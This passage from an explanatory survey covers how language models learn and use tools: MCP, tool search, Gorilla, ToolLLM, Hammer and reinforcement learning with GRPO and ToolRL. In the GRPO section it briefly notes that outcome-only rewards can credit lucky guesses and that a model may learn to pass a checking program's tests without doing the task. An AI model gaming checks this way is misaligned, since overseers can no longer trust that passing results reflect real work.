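Here $p$ is the plan, $\mathcal{P}$ is the planning model and $x_0$ is the question. The prompt consists of an instruction $\mathcal{I}$, the tool descriptions $\mathcal{M}$, rules $\mathcal{G}$ about the order of tools, and a few demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. For a question about how an advertisement tries to persuade its readers, the plan is to detect the text in the image, retrieve background knowledge, write a solution and extract the answer. Each tool receives the question and the saved results of earlier tools. If a plan breaks the rules, the software substitutes a standard one.

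With GPT-4 as the planner, Chameleon scored 98.78% on TabMWP (maths questions about tables) and 86.54% on ScienceQA (school science questions). Lu and colleagues report gains of 17 and 11 points over the best earlier prompting results, but those earlier results came from older models. GPT-4 scored 96.93% on TabMWP by just writing Python programs, and 83.99% on ScienceQA by reasoning without tools. So the wider choice of tools added 1.9 points on TabMWP and 2.6 on ScienceQA.

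Planning first saves model runs, but neither system's planner rewrites the list when a tool returns something unexpected. ReAct can respond to every result, which requires running the model again after each one.

Lu and colleagues also noticed that the demonstrations in the prompt could distort the choice of tools. On ScienceQA, ChatGPT included a knowledge-retrieval tool in 72% of its plans but a Bing search in only 3%, a bias they attribute largely to the demonstrations. GPT-4 included knowledge retrieval in 81% of its plans and a Bing search in 11%. It also consistently paired the Bing search with a tool that writes search queries, as the tool descriptions suggested, while ChatGPT did not.

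### Documentation against demonstrations

If examples can mislead a model, it might be better to leave them out. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* by giving models documentation, demonstrations, both or neither. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they used for most of the work, on three benchmarks with no demonstrations in the prompt. In NLVRv2, the model judges whether a statement about a pair of images is true.

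| Benchmark | Number of tools | No documentation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 7 | 78.25 | 79.91 |
| TabMWP | 9 | 84.13 | 92.69 |
| NLVRv2 | 20 | 0.00 | 63.40 |

With only the tools' documentation, the model did about as well on TabMWP as it did with documentation and 16 demonstrations. The same was true on NLVRv2 with 12 demonstrations. On ScienceQA, adding 10 demonstrations to the documentation slightly lowered the score.

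How much we can learn about reading documentation depends on the benchmark. GPT-3.5 scored 78.54 on ScienceQA by reasoning without any tools, so documentation could add little. On NLVRv2, the model couldn't use the image tools at all without documentation or examples. With documentation it could, but it scored 63.40, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

A fourth test used tools that the model couldn't have memorised. Hsieh and colleagues renamed 200 commands for controlling Google's cloud service, so that `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. They then wrote 50 questions that each required at least two commands. The documentation for all 200 didn't fit in the prompt, so software searched for the most relevant pages and cut them to fit. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model leaves out a correct command or adds a wrong one.

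| What the prompt contained | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.35 (average) | 0.42 to 0.44 |

A few demonstrations can't cover 200 commands. In one case, the model had seen demonstrations of copying data but none of setting a port, so it guessed the option `-P`, which a familiar Linux command uses. It used the correct option, `--port`, when it had the documentation.

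This is good evidence that documentation works better than demonstrations when there are many tools, but weaker evidence that documentation is enough. A score of 0.45 is too low for practical use in setting up cloud servers. Also, only the names of the commands were new, and a model that already knows how Google's cloud service works has less to learn from a manual than one facing an unfamiliar system.

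More recent figures from a developer support including examples. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which presents features that entered beta in November 2025, describes a tool that creates support tickets. The tool's schema lists a due date as text but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", what a user ID looks like, or when a ticket needs the reporter's contact details. Three sample calls clarify all of this. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

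The two findings are compatible. Hsieh and colleagues used real manuals, which explain their options at length, whereas a schema often gives little more than names and types. Their demonstrations showed how to solve whole tasks, so they could steer the model towards the wrong tools. Anthropic's examples belong to a single tool and show only how to fill in its arguments. A model seems to need an example mainly when the description omits a convention.

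### The Model Context Protocol

OpenAI's function calling let developers describe their tools in each request, but someone still had to write the descriptions and connect the tools to each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for both jobs. The company that runs a service writes one MCP server, a program that describes the service's tools and runs them on request. Any application with an MCP client can then use those tools. Connecting five applications to twenty services takes 100 separate connectors without a standard, but only five clients and twenty servers with MCP.

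The harness contains the client. It asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and a schema for each. The harness puts these in the prompt. When the model writes a call, the client sends it to the server as a message. An example on the official Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) looks like this, without its bookkeeping fields:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
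 "params": {"name": "search", "arguments": {"q": "otters"}}}
```

The model supplies only the name `search` and the argument `otters`. A tool provided through MCP appears in the model's prompt just like any other tool.

In December 2025, Anthropic handed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. By then there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article from the Japanese technology publisher ITmedia. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined the foundation. Claude models were making over 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible connections in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report on a talk by MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra.

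A major revision of the standard took effect on 28 July 2026. Under the old version, a server could open a session with a client and store information from its earlier requests. Now each request is self-contained, so a busy service can send it to any of its machines. If a server needs to keep track of something between requests, such as a shopping basket, it can return an identifier that the model includes as an argument in later calls. The change simplifies the servers, but the model has to keep the identifier in its context and copy it correctly.

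The revision also lets clients store a server's tool list for a period that the server sets, as an earlier post on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) explains. When a tool changes, the service edits the tool's description, and every application normally receives the new text. But an application with a stored list can keep using the old description until the period ends.

*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists priorities for the next releases, including messaging for agents and a way to establish an agent's identity. In his September talk, Soria Parra also described tools that take hours or months to finish, and servers that would supply packaged "skills" alongside their tools.

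### Searching for tools on demand

The standard doesn't specify how much of a server's tool list the model should see. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) observes that existing software usually puts the full tool descriptions and results in the context. Anthropic gives typical sizes for five popular servers.

| Server | Tools | Tokens for all descriptions | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
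| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

The last column, the third divided by the second, shows that the number of tools poorly predicts how much space their descriptions take up. Anthropic has seen descriptions use 134,000 tokens, about two-thirds of the 200,000-token window in its example, before the user had asked anything. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* treats the lack of space as a bigger problem than the expense. The descriptions take up space needed for the user's material, the model's reasoning and the tools' results, so a model can run out of room before it finishes a task.

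HuggingGPT's shortlist of popular models was an early answer to this problem, and Hsieh and colleagues' search through the cloud manuals was another. In both, software chose the descriptions before the model saw them. Anthropic's newer feature instead gives the model a search tool and lets it look for other tools when it needs them:

1. The developer supplies all the descriptions but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the prompt.
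2. The model sees the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and a few tools that it uses often.
3. When it needs something else, it writes a search such as "github". The software compares this with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools.
4. The software adds the full descriptions of the matches, typically three to five tools, to the context.
5. The model calls one of them in the usual way.

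In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the context used at the start from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, a cut of 89%, although Anthropic reports 85%.

Anthropic also reports that models chose and used tools more accurately with tool search. On its internal MCP tests, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. Tool search removes most of the tool descriptions from the prompt, so these gains imply that at least some of those descriptions had been reducing accuracy. The newer model gained much less, which suggests that it coped better with a crowded prompt, but it also had less room to improve. Anthropic compares two ways of supplying one large collection of tools and doesn't give its size, so these figures can't show how accuracy falls as the number of tools grows. Measuring that would require testing the same tasks with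 10, 50 and 200 tools in the prompt.

Search adds another way to fail, because the model can't call a tool that it doesn't find. If $r$ is the probability that the search returns the right tool and $s$ is the probability that the model then uses it correctly, a task that needs one tool succeeds with probability $r \times s$. If the search works 95% of the time, the success rate is therefore at most 95% for a task that needs one search and at most 0.95⁴, or 81%, for a task that needs four separate searches.

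How often search works depends on who writes the query. In the ToolSense tests, the text-embedding search used the user's own words and failed on nearly half of the vague requests. With Anthropic's search feature, the model writes the query, so it can turn a vague request into specific terms and try again if nothing useful comes back. The model still needs some indication that a suitable tool exists, so Anthropic advises developers to list the available services in the prompt and keep the three to five most-used tools permanently loaded. Anthropic considers search less beneficial when there are fewer than 10 tools.

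### Calling tools from code

Tool results can take up even more of the context than tool descriptions do. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which team members overspent their travel budget. For a team of 20, the model makes 20 requests for expense records, and each returns 50 to 100 items. In a ReAct-style loop, more than 1,000 items enter the context, and the model has to add them up by generating text.

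Alternatively, the model can write a program that calls the tools. The software turns each tool description into a Python function, and the model writes a script with a loop that requests every person's expenses, adds them up and compares the totals with the limits. The script pauses whenever it needs a tool's result, which goes to the script rather than to the model. Only what the script prints, in this case two or three names, enters the model's context. Chameleon similarly plans a sequence of tools in advance, but a program can also contain loops, conditions and arithmetic.

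On complex research tasks, this approach reduced Anthropic's average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy improved less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

The drawback of this method is that the model writes code for results it hasn't seen, so the tool's description needs to explain the format of the output as well as the arguments. Mistakes can also be harder to notice. The sample script in Anthropic's post adds up all of a person's expenses and compares the total with the travel limit. If the records included a new laptop, the script would count it as travel, and the model would receive a plausible list of names with no sign of the error. A model that read the items one by one might have caught it. Anthropic recommends the ordinary method for tasks where the model should consider all the intermediate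 results.

### Similar tools and poor descriptions

Even when the prompt has plenty of space, a model can confuse similar tools. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Confusing these two could send a private message to a whole group. MCP probably makes such confusion more common, because the people who write one server's tool descriptions don't know which other servers a user will connect. Their descriptions may be clear on their own but not explain how each tool differs from similar ones.

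Adding tools can also lower a model's score on questions it could have handled without them. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) tested six models on three types of task and found that giving them automated access to MCP tools reduced accuracy by an average of 9.5%. The study attributes the drop to friction between the retrieved material and the model's own reasoning. ReAct's small loss on HotpotQA three years earlier fits this pattern, since unhelpful search results also disrupted the model's reasoning. Developers now train many models to use tools they know only from descriptions, so the 2025 figure may not apply to newer ones.

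There is less evidence about how much the quality of a description matters. Hsieh and colleagues studied this by cutting the cloud manuals to different lengths. Scores improved up to about 600 words and then fell, which they attributed to models of the time struggling with long texts. But shortening a manual only removes information, and false information is likely to be worse. A good model may notice that something is missing and ask the user, or try a call and read the error message. If a description numbers the days wrongly, however, the service returns a real forecast for the wrong day, with no error message. The harness doesn't compare a description with what the program does, so an error, whether accidental or deliberate, can go unnoticed until someone checks the answer against another source.

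## Can a model be trained to use tools it has never seen?

Most developers now combine the two approaches. They fine-tune a model on many tools and put each tool's description in the training prompt. The weights should then pick up the general skill of turning a description into a call, while the prompt supplies the particular tool. With $q$ for the user's request, $D$ for the tool descriptions and $a$ for the correct call, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise

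$$\sum_{(q, D, a)} \log p_{\theta}(a \mid q, D)$$

over examples in which $D$ keeps changing. Toolformer's training, by contrast, had no $D$ at all.

A model can do well on this objective without using $D$, by memorising which call goes with which kind of request, but this works only for tools in the training data. Researchers therefore test what a model has learned on unseen tools, meaning those absent from its tool-use training. Documentation for these tools may still have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

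### Gorilla: training with the manual open

Patil and colleagues collected documentation for 1,645 machine-learning APIs from three public hubs. They had GPT-4 write ten requests for each API and told it not to mention the API's name. They trained two versions of their model, Gorilla, one with this documentation in the prompt and one without.

The calls were hard to score because the hubs offer more than 40 models for image classification alone, and running the code wouldn't show which one the request required. Patil and colleagues parsed each call into a syntax tree, with the function at the root and its arguments as branches, and looked for a match in their database. For `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, the function, repository and model name must all match, but the optional last argument is ignored. They classed a call as a hallucination if it matched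 nothing in the database, and as an ordinary error if it used a real API that was wrong for the request.

The table gives the percentage of correct calls on two of the hubs.

| Documentation in the test prompt | Trained without it: Torch Hub | Trained without it: TensorFlow Hub | Trained with it: Torch Hub | Trained with it: TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.13 | 83.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Top result of a keyword search | 37.63 | 34.30 | 40.32 | 41.89 |
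| The correct page | 54.83 | 82.91 | 67.20 | 94.16 |

The version trained without documentation had memorised the APIs and did slightly worse when given the correct page. The version trained with documentation hallucinated every call for these hubs when it had no page to read, even though its training had covered the same APIs. When the keyword search returned the wrong page, the model tended to follow it. On Torch Hub, 55% of its calls were then real calls to the wrong API, and only 4% were hallucinations.

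Larger models could already read documentation this well. Given the correct documentation page, GPT-3.5 scored 66.31 on Torch Hub without Gorilla's training, while the original LLaMA-7B scored 16.12. Gorilla's training brought the smaller model up to GPT-3.5's level.

Patil and colleagues also claim that Gorilla adapts when documentation changes. In their example, a user wants to remove the background from a picture, and the documentation recommends a model called `fcn_resnet50`. When the researchers changed this to `fcn_resnet101`, Gorilla's call changed to match, as it did when they changed the repository. They give only this one example, without a score. The main test doesn't show whether Gorilla can use unseen APIs either, because only the requests were new. Each API had ten requests split between training and testing, so nearly every API in the test would also have appeared in training.

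### Function calling becomes a product

OpenAI released a version of this combination in June 2023, a few weeks after the Gorilla paper. According to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to detect from the user's input when a function was needed and to reply in JSON with arguments that fit the developer's description of the function. JSON is a standard text format for structured data.

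Function calling therefore needs only the developer's description of the function, not ReAct-style examples in the prompt. That function might exist only within the developer's company, so the feature is useful only if the skill transfers to unseen tools. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe the training data, so it can't show how well the skill transfers.

Developers can also put knowledge of their own tools into a model's weights. OpenAI's guide *Fine tuning with function-calling* covers how to train a model further so that its function calls are more accurate and reliable.

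### ToolLLM: practice on 16,000 APIs

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang et al., July 2023) directly tested the use of unseen tools. Its training set, ToolBench, uses real services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The researchers began with 53,190 APIs and removed the broken or unreliable ones, leaving 16,464 APIs grouped into 3,451 tools.

ChatGPT wrote the requests. For each batch, it received the documentation of a few APIs and three examples written by human experts, and it had to invent requests that would need those APIs. Two tools picked at random rarely belong in one natural request, so the tools for each multi-tool request came from the same category or collection on RapidAPI.

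ChatGPT also produced the solutions, using OpenAI's then-new function calling, and the real services responded to its calls. In a ReAct-style loop, it could make one bad call and never recover. Qin and colleagues therefore gave it a function for giving up. When ChatGPT called it, the software returned to an earlier step, showed ChatGPT what it had already tried there and prompted it to try something different. The search followed each path as far as it would go before backing up, and stopped at the first one that led to an answer.

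In a trial, ChatGPT solved 35.3% of the requests with ReAct and 63.8% with this search. Some of that gain came from extra attempts, since repeating ReAct until it cost as much as the search solved 44.5%. The researchers kept only the successful paths, which gave them 126,486 training examples.

ToolLLaMA is the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on these examples. The table shows the percentage of single-tool requests that each model completed with the search procedure. Every model received the descriptions of the right APIs.

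| Test requests | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests for tools in the training data | 57.0 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| Unseen tools from a familiar category | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Unseen tools from an unseen category | 62.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on unseen tools than on familiar ones, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also scored higher on the last two rows, so those requests were probably easier. ToolLLaMA trailed GPT-4 by 3 points on familiar tools, 10.5 on unseen tools and 5 on unseen categories. The wider gaps could mean that ToolLLaMA is somewhat worse at using unseen tools, or they could be due to chance, since each row covers only about 200 requests.

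The training itself clearly mattered. Vicuna and Alpaca, two LLaMA models fine-tuned for general dialogue, completed none of the requests.

A second experiment is more convincing because other researchers wrote the test and a syntax-tree check determined which calls were correct. Qin and colleagues ran ToolLLaMA on Gorilla's benchmark, which tests calls to machine-learning libraries instead of web services. With the correct documentation in the prompt, ToolLLaMA scored within 6 points of Gorilla on TensorFlow Hub and about 7 on Torch Hub, although it had not trained on any of the APIs.

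### Problems with ToolBench

In the main experiment, ChatGPT wrote the requests for both training and testing, solved the training requests and judged the results. ToolLLaMA was therefore tested on unseen tools with requests in a style it already knew from training. ChatGPT agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of its decisions about whether a model had completed a request.

The training data also has many errors. *Quality Matters* (2024) used automated checks on ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, a smaller dataset, and found that more than a third of the examples in each had wrong arguments. ToolLLaMA still completed most of its test requests. Either a model can learn to call tools from flawed examples, or the judge overlooked wrong arguments. It's hard to tell which from the pass rates.

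A model's score could also depend on the day of the test because, as *ParaTool* (2026) explains, some real services go offline, limit how often a user can call them or change the format of their responses. *StableToolBench* (2024) made scores steadier by replacing the live services with stored responses and a server simulated by GPT-4. However, when no stored response exists, models are tested on GPT-4's imitation of the service.

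Newer benchmarks that use a language model as the judge can still be unstable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reran one of them, LiveMCPBench, with its default settings, and the scores changed by nearly 20 points even though the tested model stayed the same. The differences between familiar and unseen tools in the ToolLLM table are all smaller than that.

Still, a second model has shown the same pattern as ToolLLaMA. In *MetaTool*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on the same solutions. It completed 32.1% of the requests for familiar tools, 39.0% for unseen tools and 36.4% for unseen categories. These scores are lower than ToolLLaMA's when it could try several paths, because LLaMA-3 had only one path per request, in the style of ReAct. When also limited to one path, ToolLLaMA scored 25.0%, 29.0% and 33.0%.

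Wang and colleagues suspected that worked solutions teach a model to solve tasks but not to understand its tools, so they added 650,000 exercises about individual tool calls. The model had to predict what a call would do, work out which call had produced a given result, or judge whether a call would fail. The scores rose to 42.5%, 41.8% and 43.3%.

The gain was 10.4 points on familiar tools but only 2.8 on unseen ones, where one might expect the largest gain if these exercises taught a general understanding of tools. The improved model had also trained on about six times as many examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the kind of exercise and how much from the extra examples.

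### The habit of always calling something

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to call tools when it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested the same two models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate benchmark. In one part, none of the available tools suits the request, and the model should decline to call any. The model trained only on ToolBench solutions declined 8.3% of the time, the one with the extra exercises 25.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo 79.8%. The two fine-tuned models had no examples of declining to learn from, because the right response in the ToolBench training data always includes a tool call.

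In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) noticed the same side effect while training small models for phones. They took 7,500 examples from an existing training set, removed the correct function from the options in each, and changed the right answer to an empty list. Adding more of these examples made the model better at declining but worse at calling functions when it should. In their experiments, the best overall balance came with about 10% of these examples in the training data.

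### Reading the description or recognising the name

A model can also call an unseen tool successfully because its name looks familiar. For example, most of what a caller needs to know about `forecast_weather` is clear from its name. Lin and colleagues give cases where relying on familiar names causes errors. A model that learned to query a database with `fetch_data` may choose a function with the same name that does something else. Similarly, if every `timeout` in training was a whole number of seconds, the model may write `10` for a tool whose description asks for `"10s"`.

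To measure this dependence, Lin and colleagues replaced the names in a test set with random strings but left the descriptions alone. The weather function might become:

```
xk7qp(v3r, m8t)
Returns the temperature, wind and precipitation in a city.
v3r: the name of the city
m8t: the number of days from today
```

Everything needed for the call `xk7qp("Shanghai", 3)` is still there, but the score of xLAM, a roughly one-billion-parameter model trained for function calling, fell sharply.

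To fix this, Lin and colleagues masked names during training as well. In the training data for their Hammer models, they replaced function and argument names with random strings and changed the correct answers to match. They also randomised the default values of arguments and stated the new values in the descriptions. A model can't memorise a name that is random, so it has to use the description. On the masked test, Hammer's score fell much less than xLAM's.

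The benefit carries over to tests with ordinary names, though unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained a Hammer version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which comes from the model family xLAM is built on, and compared it with the 7-billion-parameter xLAM on five test sets. Hammer's average F1 score for choosing the function and filling in its arguments was 74.94, against 67.65 for xLAM. Hammer scored 83.35 on Nexus Raven, against 57.50 for xLAM, but was 4 to 6 points behind on both parts of API-Bank.

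Hammer's training also included the examples of declining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of masking. A smaller experiment varied only the share of masked examples. Heavy masking slowed learning on the training dataset but improved performance on a different one.

A model's performance can drop after renaming even if it hadn't memorised the original names. Random strings carry no information and may be harder to copy, and Hammer had been trained to copy them. *ALIAS* (2026) shows this effect with formal specifications, which are precise descriptions of how software should behave. Renaming lowered a model's success rate by 4.9 points even on tasks it had never seen, where memory couldn't have helped. Some of xLAM's loss may have the same cause.

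More recent models vary in how much they rely on meaningful tool names. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) renamed 15 tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept their descriptions. Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 100% accuracy, but Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. The base version of Gemma, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, fell from 73% to 47%. The test was evidently easy for Qwen and Llama, so a harder one might show that they also rely on names to some extent.

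Tool names are also useful, and developers can choose better ones. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) improves small models' performance by renaming tools to fit what the model learned in pretraining, without changing the model. For instance, `Figlet`, a program that turns text into large lettering, becomes `ascii_converter`. Software developers who compared old and new names preferred the new one more than half the time and the old one about 10% of the time. Names therefore give a model real information, and relying on them causes errors mainly when a tool's name and description disagree.

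### When developers edit a tool

Developers may rename an argument, leave an outdated example in a description or add a new tool that resembles an old one, but they rarely replace names with random strings. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested these more common changes on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Mild changes turned 22 correct calls into wrong ones on 300 requests drawn from dialogues, and heavier changes did the same to 45 calls on 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard.

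Most of the damage in the dialogue test came from adding a similar tool. Renamed arguments and edited descriptions did less harm on their own. But the original requests offered only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose until the researchers added a second. With 20 tools in the prompt, a misleading description might do more harm, because it could also lead the model to choose the wrong tool.

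Nearly all the newly wrong calls were invalid or incomplete, so software could detect them by checking each call against the tool's schema. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the software send the model a list of the errors and ask for a corrected call. If the model had left out the tool's name, the software first asked it to choose again from the available tools. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on the dialogue requests and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the other requests. Asking again without explanation raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points in separate runs. So the model could usually use the edited tools correctly once it was told what was wrong with its call.

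This repair works only if a schema check detects the mistake. The check would miss a change like the weather service's renumbered days. The study doesn't cover such changes because it changed only how the tools looked, not what they did.

Current models may have more trouble with a tool's results than with its name or description. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 16 simulated tools, disrupting one stage of tool use at a time. The tests disguised tool names and blurred descriptions, made the user's request vague, altered the tool's results, or simulated failures such as timeouts. Altering the results, for example by removing evidence or adding misleading values, lowered success the most.

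## What does reinforcement learning add?

Most of the training methods described so far have the model imitate recorded tool calls. These recordings show correct calls but leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. ToolLLM, for example, kept only the paths that led to an answer, so its model saw few mistakes or recoveries. Hu and colleagues argue that fixed examples often do too little to teach a model to explore, recover from errors and adapt over long tasks. They count this among the reasons that research has moved towards reinforcement learning since 2024.

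A recording also shows only one way to do a task, even when several would work. For example, a model can find next week's average temperature in Beijing with seven separate tool calls or with one program. If the recording uses seven calls, training the model to imitate it makes the model less likely to write the program, even though the program would work just as well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces whichever ones succeed.

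### WebGPT: learning from human judges

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of the two methods in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a summary of the current page and replied with a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

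The training had three stages:

1. People answered about 6,000 questions with the browser, and the model learned to imitate their commands.
2. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models. Nakano and colleagues used their choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer a score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.
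3. The model answered new questions, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO made higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

With the largest model, people preferred answers produced after reinforcement learning to those produced after imitation alone 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The reward model helped more when it was used to select answers than when it was used for reinforcement learning. When the imitation model wrote 64 answers to each question and the software kept the one with the highest score, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to this method brought little benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of their final system.

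People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, which imitation alone would be unlikely to achieve. The human comparisons were therefore valuable, but reinforcement learning was not the best way to use them. One reason may be that the software can visit many more websites over 64 attempts and then choose among the attempts with hindsight. But making 64 attempts requires far more computation per question, whereas reinforcement learning adds none after training.

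### One training step

Developers now often replace the human judges with a program that checks the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a tool-using model, one step goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, following the model's probabilities.
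2. The harness runs any tool calls and inserts the results, as usual.
3. A program gives each finished attempt a reward.
4. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and the tokens in below-average attempts less probable.

The difference from the average is called the advantage. With $G$ attempts and reward $R_i$ for attempt $i$, it is

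$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose it is Tuesday and the user wants Friday's temperature in Shanghai, so the correct value of N is 3. This time the forecast service includes the date in its reply. Here are four invented attempts, with a reward of 1 for the right temperature and 0 for anything else.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool with N set to 3 and reports the result | 1 | +0.5 |
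| Calls it with N set to 4, gets Saturday's forecast, calls again with 3 and reports the result | 1 | +0.5 |
| Calls it with N set to 4 and reports Saturday's temperature as Friday's | 0 | −0.5 |
| Makes up a temperature without a call | 0 | −0.5 |

Many versions of the method also divide by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1.

Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, including mistakes. Training on the second attempt therefore reinforces the wrong first call along with the correction. But the third attempt begins with the same wrong call and has a negative advantage, so the two effects on that call roughly cancel. The correction appears only in a successful attempt, so it becomes more likely, and the model can learn to recover from an error without recorded examples of recovery.

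Lambert's lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, from his course on training language models, explains that the training software leaves the tool's results out of the loss, even though they are in the context. The model shouldn't learn to predict what an external system will return. If the loss included those results, training on the first attempt would also make the model more likely to write the forecast itself.

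A further rule keeps each update small. For each token $t$, the training software compares the probability under the new weights with the probability under the weights that produced the attempt. With $r_t$ for the ratio of the two, GRPO maximises

$$\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\right)$$

averaged over the tokens and attempts. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.30, raising it to 0.36 improves the score, but raising it further doesn't.

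As in TALM, this reward depends only on the final answer. The fourth attempt would have received full marks for a lucky guess, so the reward doesn't reliably discourage hallucination. The reward also doesn't account for whether the model should have refused the task, and a model may learn to pass the checking program's tests without doing the task.

If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a task that the model completes 1% of the time, a group of four contains no success about 96% of the time. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model completes only some of the time, and they often give it some tool-use practice before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek does this by prompting the model to make tool calls during its reasoning. The results aren't robust, but some attempts succeed, and reinforcement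 learning can build on those successes.

*ToolVision* (2026), a method for training models to use image tools, makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can discover new behaviour in principle but in practice mainly refines what this first stage of fine-tuning has made possible. The group calculation partly supports this, since training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in any attempt.

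### ToolRL: partial credit

A reward of 1 or 0 treats a call with one wrong argument the same as a call to the wrong tool. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit instead. An attempt earns 1 point if its reasoning, tool calls and reply are in the required format. It also gets a second score, based on how many tool names, argument names and argument values match the recorded correct calls, rescaled to between −3 and 3.

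For the Shanghai question, the correct call has one tool name, one set of argument names and two values, so a perfect match earns 4 points before rescaling. The table applies the formula to four calls, all in the right format.

| The model's call | Points out of 4 | Correctness score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, Shanghai, N = 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Right tool, Shanghai, N = 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
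| Right tool, Shanghai, N missing | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| A different tool with different arguments | 0 | −3 | −2 |

A group can now be informative even if none of its calls is fully correct. But the reward depends on a recorded call for every step, so a different route that would also work gets a low score. ToolRL therefore doesn't address the one-route problem in training. It tests whether a model learns more from the same examples by trying and being scored than by copying the answers.

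Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples, a quarter of them Hammer examples with random tool names. The next table gives accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard and on API-Bank, which tests tool calls in conversations. "Imitation" means fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples.

| Model | Berkeley: untrained | Imitation | ToolRL | API-Bank: untrained | Imitation | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
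| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 59.1 |

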